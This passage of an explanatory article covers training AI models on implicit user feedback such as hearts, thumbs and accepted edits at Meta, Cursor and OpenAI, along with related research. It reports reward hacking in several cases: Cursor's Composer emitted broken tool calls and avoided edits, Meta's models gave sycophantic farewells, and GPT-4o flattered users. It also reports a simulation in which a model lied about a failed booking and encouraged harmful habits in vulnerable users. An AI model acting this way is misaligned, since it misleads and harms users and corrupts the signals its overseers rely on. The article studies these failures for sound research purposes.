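Here $z$ represents the meaning of a prompt and response as a list of numbers, $r_i$ is the recorded label, $\hat r_j$ is the predicted score, and $\ell$ measures their disagreement. The mismatch between two examples is small when they have similar meanings and the label agrees with the prediction. Optimal transport finds the set of matches with the smallest total mismatch. SelectiveRM matches only a chosen share of the data, so the labels with the largest mismatch have no effect on the update.

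The best share to match is roughly one minus the share of wrong labels, so the developer still needs to estimate the noise. SelectiveRM was tested on the same three curated datasets that Wang and colleagues used for ImplicitRM, with some labels artificially flipped. It raised $R^2$ from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best competing methods came close, at 0.275, 0.456 and 0.752.

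Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on correct labels being more consistent than wrong ones. In the earlier example, 80% of the labels on refusals were wrong in the same direction. Those wrong labels are consistent with one another, so SelectiveRM would probably discard the correct ones.

### What the scorer inherits

Nie and colleagues trained models to predict user signals at Meta and found several biases caused by when and where people react. Users often skipped the thumbs-up button after a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, so the model learned to favour long answers over questions. Users also tended to press it at the end of a conversation, where flattery and farewells are common. Nie and colleagues say this bias reproduced the sycophancy that OpenAI had identified in ChatGPT.

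The share of positive reactions also varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict reactions from the use alone, without assessing the response. The reward model's scores also depended too much on the mood of earlier messages. GRPO would subtract much of both effects, because every response in a group follows the same conversation. But if the reward model has learned little else, the remaining differences will be mostly noise, which normalisation will amplify. The subtraction would not remove a bias towards flattery, because some responses in a group flatter the user more than others.

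Reward models also become outdated. Nie and colleagues trained one on annotators' comparisons up to September 2024. It was right on 72.5% of comparisons from the latest batch in that period, but on only 56–58% of those from the next three batches. Retraining on newer comparisons restored its accuracy. A reward model trained on WildChat has to judge responses from models much newer than those WildChat's users reacted to, so it may need fresh reactions just as often.

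Even a current and unbiased reward model would predict a typical user's reaction, though this is at least a user's reaction rather than an annotator's. If a user asks for a letter to their landlord, they may complain that the draft is too formal because the landlord is a friend. WildReward can learn how often users object to formal letters, but it scores a new response without the complaint as input, so the score can't reflect this user's friendship with the landlord.

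## What happened when companies trained on live user signals?

Reward models trained on WildChat learn from people who were talking to a different model. A company with a live product can instead release its newly trained model, record how users react, and train again on those reactions, so the replies in its data come from a recent version of the model. But the model then influences its own labels, because users can react only to the replies it writes, and those replies can change how users react or whether they react at all.

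Four companies have described what happened when they trained on users' reactions: JD.com with shopping recommendations, which improved slightly in a live test; Meta with a chatbot; Cursor with a code editor; and OpenAI with ChatGPT.

### Hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from Meta's assistant would receive a heart. Users leave a heart on about 0.1% of replies, so the 100,000 hearts in the training data correspond to roughly 100 million replies. They added 900,000 replies without hearts and labelled them 0, which treats the lack of a heart as dislike.

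None of these examples came in pairs. To check that a model could learn to rank from single labels, the researchers took a curated Anthropic dataset, kept one response from each pair, and labelled it good or bad. The resulting reward model was 3% less accurate at ranking than one trained on the intact pairs, and the gap became marginal above 100,000 examples.

On later conversations, the heart model scored a reply with a heart above a reply without one 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy probably comes from recognising the kind of conversation, because hearts cluster in friendly chats. In a second test, which removed this advantage, Han and colleagues ran ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the predicted scores for each. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts when each version went live in an A/B test, which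 gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the correlation is strong even at the low end. However, Meta had not trained any of the ten to earn hearts, and a score that predicts well can stop doing so once a policy learns to raise it.

The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three rewards: the heart score, and separate scores for helpfulness and safety learned from annotators' comparisons. They used an optimiser called CRRAFT rather than DPO or GRPO. It samples four replies to a prompt, trains the policy on the best one, and penalises drift from the starting model. They trained three versions of the policy, keeping the weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) fixed and varying the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from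 real users in the A/B test.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

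Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, but percentages mean little on a scale without a natural zero. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, so by the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. They would prefer the baseline's reply to the moderate version's about 52% of the time. Safety violations rose by about 1.4 percentage points in both versions.

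Part of the safety problem was that users rarely leave hearts on refusals, so the reward model gave justified refusals low scores. The researchers used a small safety classifier to remove unsafe examples from the reward model's training data, but this helped only marginally, possibly because removing unsafe replies with hearts still left the justified refusals without any. Peng and colleagues had far more success by relabelling the refusals. Meta kept the unfiltered data and relied on the separate safety reward to offset the bias.

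The heart model's predictions were fairly accurate. The average predicted score rose by 18% and 33%, and both figures fall within the 95% confidence intervals for the measured changes, roughly 1–19% and 19–37%. Those intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts, so the real uncertainty is larger and the moderate version's gain is less secure than it looks. But hearts were a flawed goal, because users often leave one as a goodbye. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The aggressive version learned to end conversations with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" when the user wasn't leaving. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and received a cheerful farewell each time. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

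The farewells explain little of the 28% gain in hearts, though. If they earn hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share of replies by about two percentage points adds only about 2% to the total. The main change Han and colleagues found was a more positive, bubbly tone, while length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones.

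It is unclear whether this made the assistant better. Meta had chosen hearts partly because new users who gave them were more likely to stay, but the paper reports no change in retention for the three versions. As future work, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score, which should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

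### Accepted suggestions and surviving edits at Cursor

Cursor is a code editor that took the name Grok Build in November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how the company trains Tab on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

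Suppose the developers want Tab to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. They can give an accepted suggestion a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

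A programmer sees one suggestion at a time, so GRPO would have no group to compare it with. Cursor uses policy gradient methods, the broader family to which GRPO belongs. In their basic form, the reward itself sets the strength of the update:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the code and $a$ is what the model does. The developers set the reward for silence to exactly zero, which fixes in advance which rewards count as good, so they don't need a group average.

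The formula holds only if the actions come from the current policy $\pi_\theta$. If the old version made a certain kind of suggestion 50% of the time and the new version makes it 10% of the time, the old data contain five times as many examples of it as the new version would produce. Cursor therefore must release each new version to users before taking the next training step. One round of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

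The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Assuming programmers worked at the same pace, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so almost all of the suggestions that disappeared were ones they would have rejected.

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In each cycle, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' behaviour into rewards, and updates the model. It then runs its own tests on the new version and releases it if nothing has got noticeably worse. A cycle takes about five hours.

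The Composer post doesn't name the optimiser. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an algorithm close to Dr. GRPO, but for training in simulated sessions, where the model can attempt the same task several times.

Jackson and colleagues report that in A/B tests with Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses arrived 10.3% sooner. They give no confidence intervals or user counts. Part of the reward also came from the model's edits, so the first result is not an independent check on the training.

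The system needs large batches because these effects are so small. Suppose 10% of interactions lead to a dissatisfied follow-up, and a better model reduces that to 9.7%. Each model would need about 79,000 interactions for the difference to be twice its standard error. A training update has to detect the effects of many separate choices, and most of those effects are smaller than the difference between two whole models.

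Jackson and colleagues also want on-policy data because training on old data makes overshooting more likely. If users of an earlier version preferred shorter explanations, training on its log will keep shortening the explanations even after they have become too short. Only feedback from users of the new version can show that this has happened.

#### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Cursor's Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, and Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. In the basic policy gradient formula, discarding an example is equivalent to giving it a reward of zero. If a genuine attempt at a hard task succeeds 20% of the time, with rewards of +1 for success and −1 for failure, its average reward is −0.6. The updates then make genuine attempts less likely, and because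 probabilities must sum to one, unpenalised outputs such as broken calls become more likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

In the other hack, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. This looked more like good behaviour, since asking is often right when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to avoid edits never reversed, and the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

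Meta's models trained on heart reactions asked fewer questions, while Cursor's asked more. In both products, asking a question tends to delay the user's feedback, which meant missing a possible heart at Meta and avoiding a possible penalty at Cursor. Neither change shows that users wanted more or fewer questions.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

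OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, alongside changes involving ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI says it used reinforcement learning but doesn't name the algorithm or give the reward weights.

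Individually harmless changes can combine to encourage flattery. Suppose a flattering reply loses 1 point on the primary reward, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points in its favour. With one or two of the changes, the reply still loses points overall, so a developer who tests each change separately would see nothing wrong. With all three, it gains 1.2 points and loses 1, so training starts to favour it.

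OpenAI's test results before release also looked good, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Several versions of the update had reached the A/B test. Users preferred the replies of one version, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations and validated users too readily. When OpenAI investigated after the release, it found that the training had put too much weight on exchanges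 that users liked.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI's post says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

The rollback only partly fixed the sycophancy. OpenAI returned to GG, a March version with useful gains in mathematics, science and coding, but GG was one of the last couple of updates, which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. GPT-5, which was less validating, became the default in August.

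### How a model shapes its own labels

Fresh data can correct a reward model that predicts users' reactions badly, but retraining on it will repeat the mistake if the reactions are a poor guide to quality. If Meta had retrained its heart model on conversations with the aggressive version, the new model would still have favoured farewells as long as users kept leaving hearts on them. The log would also have contained about four times as many farewells.

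*Interconnects*, an AI newsletter, argues that sycophancy probably also arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Nearly every implicit label comes from the person who wrote the prompt, and that user has more reason than an annotator to enjoy praise for the idea behind the request.

Researchers had simulated this kind of loop before the GPT-4o update. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. Language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the ratings with KTO and used the updated model in the next round.

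In one scenario, the user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to give it. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

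The researchers had designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so the result is not surprising by itself. In the more important experiment, only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy scenario were easy to influence. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful habits, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the background information didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

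This strategy earns the most reward. To see why, suppose a thumbs-up counts as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1, and that 98% of users like sound advice and dislike harmful encouragement, while the other 2% have the opposite preferences.

| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.96 |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | −0.96 |
| Each group gets what it likes | 1.00 |

A policy that can tell vulnerable users from other users can exploit the first group without serving the second any worse. The improvement from exploiting the vulnerable group is only 0.04, so a developer looking at average satisfaction would see a slightly better model. Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the model trained with 2% vulnerable users, and it scored about the same as before training.

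The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix safety data into every round of training. This improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. The second was to use GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training, much as a reward-model filter removes bad pairs from a log. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them, which the filter was worse at recognising.

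Filtering is easier on a fixed log because the errors a filter misses don't become more common. In a live loop, the policy trains on whatever passes the filter and then produces more of it. A filter's good performance on last month's conversations is therefore weak evidence that it will work on next month's.

Williams and colleagues simulated their users because they considered an experiment with real people too costly and possibly unethical. They argue that the simulated feedback is plausible at least for certain minorities of users. The GPT-4o update is consistent with their broader warning about user feedback, but it flattered users in general, so it doesn't confirm their finding about targeting particular users.

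Labels can also affect later training when the model's own answers are reused as training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score answers higher if they contained creature words. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest. The habit also spread to conversations without the personality. OpenAI found many such answers in the data later used for supervised training of GPT-5.5, which would have strengthened the habit. The original reward did not come from users' reactions, but a company that trains on hearts or thumbs and then reuses the winning replies as examples would create the same kind of loop.

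### Do live users expose the hacks?

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to detect. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and there may be no other sign of the problem. Users who need working code are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes, in their words, "a bug report that we can use to improve our training system."

At Cursor, a broken tool call leaves a task unfinished, and a sharp fall in the number of edits is easy to see on a chart. Programmers can also run the code, so many bad answers soon become obvious. Cursor releases a new version every few hours, so a fix can reach users the same day.

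Jackson and colleagues state explicitly that the reward has to capture what users really want. A further condition is that somebody has to notice the failure. Flattery pleases the person who would have to report it, and a user who believes a false booking confirmation may not discover the truth until the day of the flight, when their thumbs-up is already in the training data.

The GPT-4o episode supports both sides. Within days of the full release, complaints exposed a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed. But the A/B test also involved live use, and users' reactions in it favoured the worse model. The complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, who posted examples in public. GG, which was less extreme, had been in use since late March without a similar backlash.

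In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first responded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That is sensible if a developer can measure long-term satisfaction. But users were more likely to return daily to HH, the flattering model, so a return rate measured over days would also have favoured it. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that OpenAI had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. The post did not describe the new training method, and it still listed daily, weekly and monthly return as signs that ChatGPT was useful.

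OpenAI's changes to its release process were more specific. It added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some models so that users could give direct feedback.

In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI also describes using reasoning models to search past conversations for users who became more upset or discouraged as they went on, even if they never reported an error. The models then assess whether ChatGPT did something to cause this. As long as OpenAI uses these signs of dissatisfaction only to find problems, and not as a reward, training gives ChatGPT no direct incentive to suppress them.
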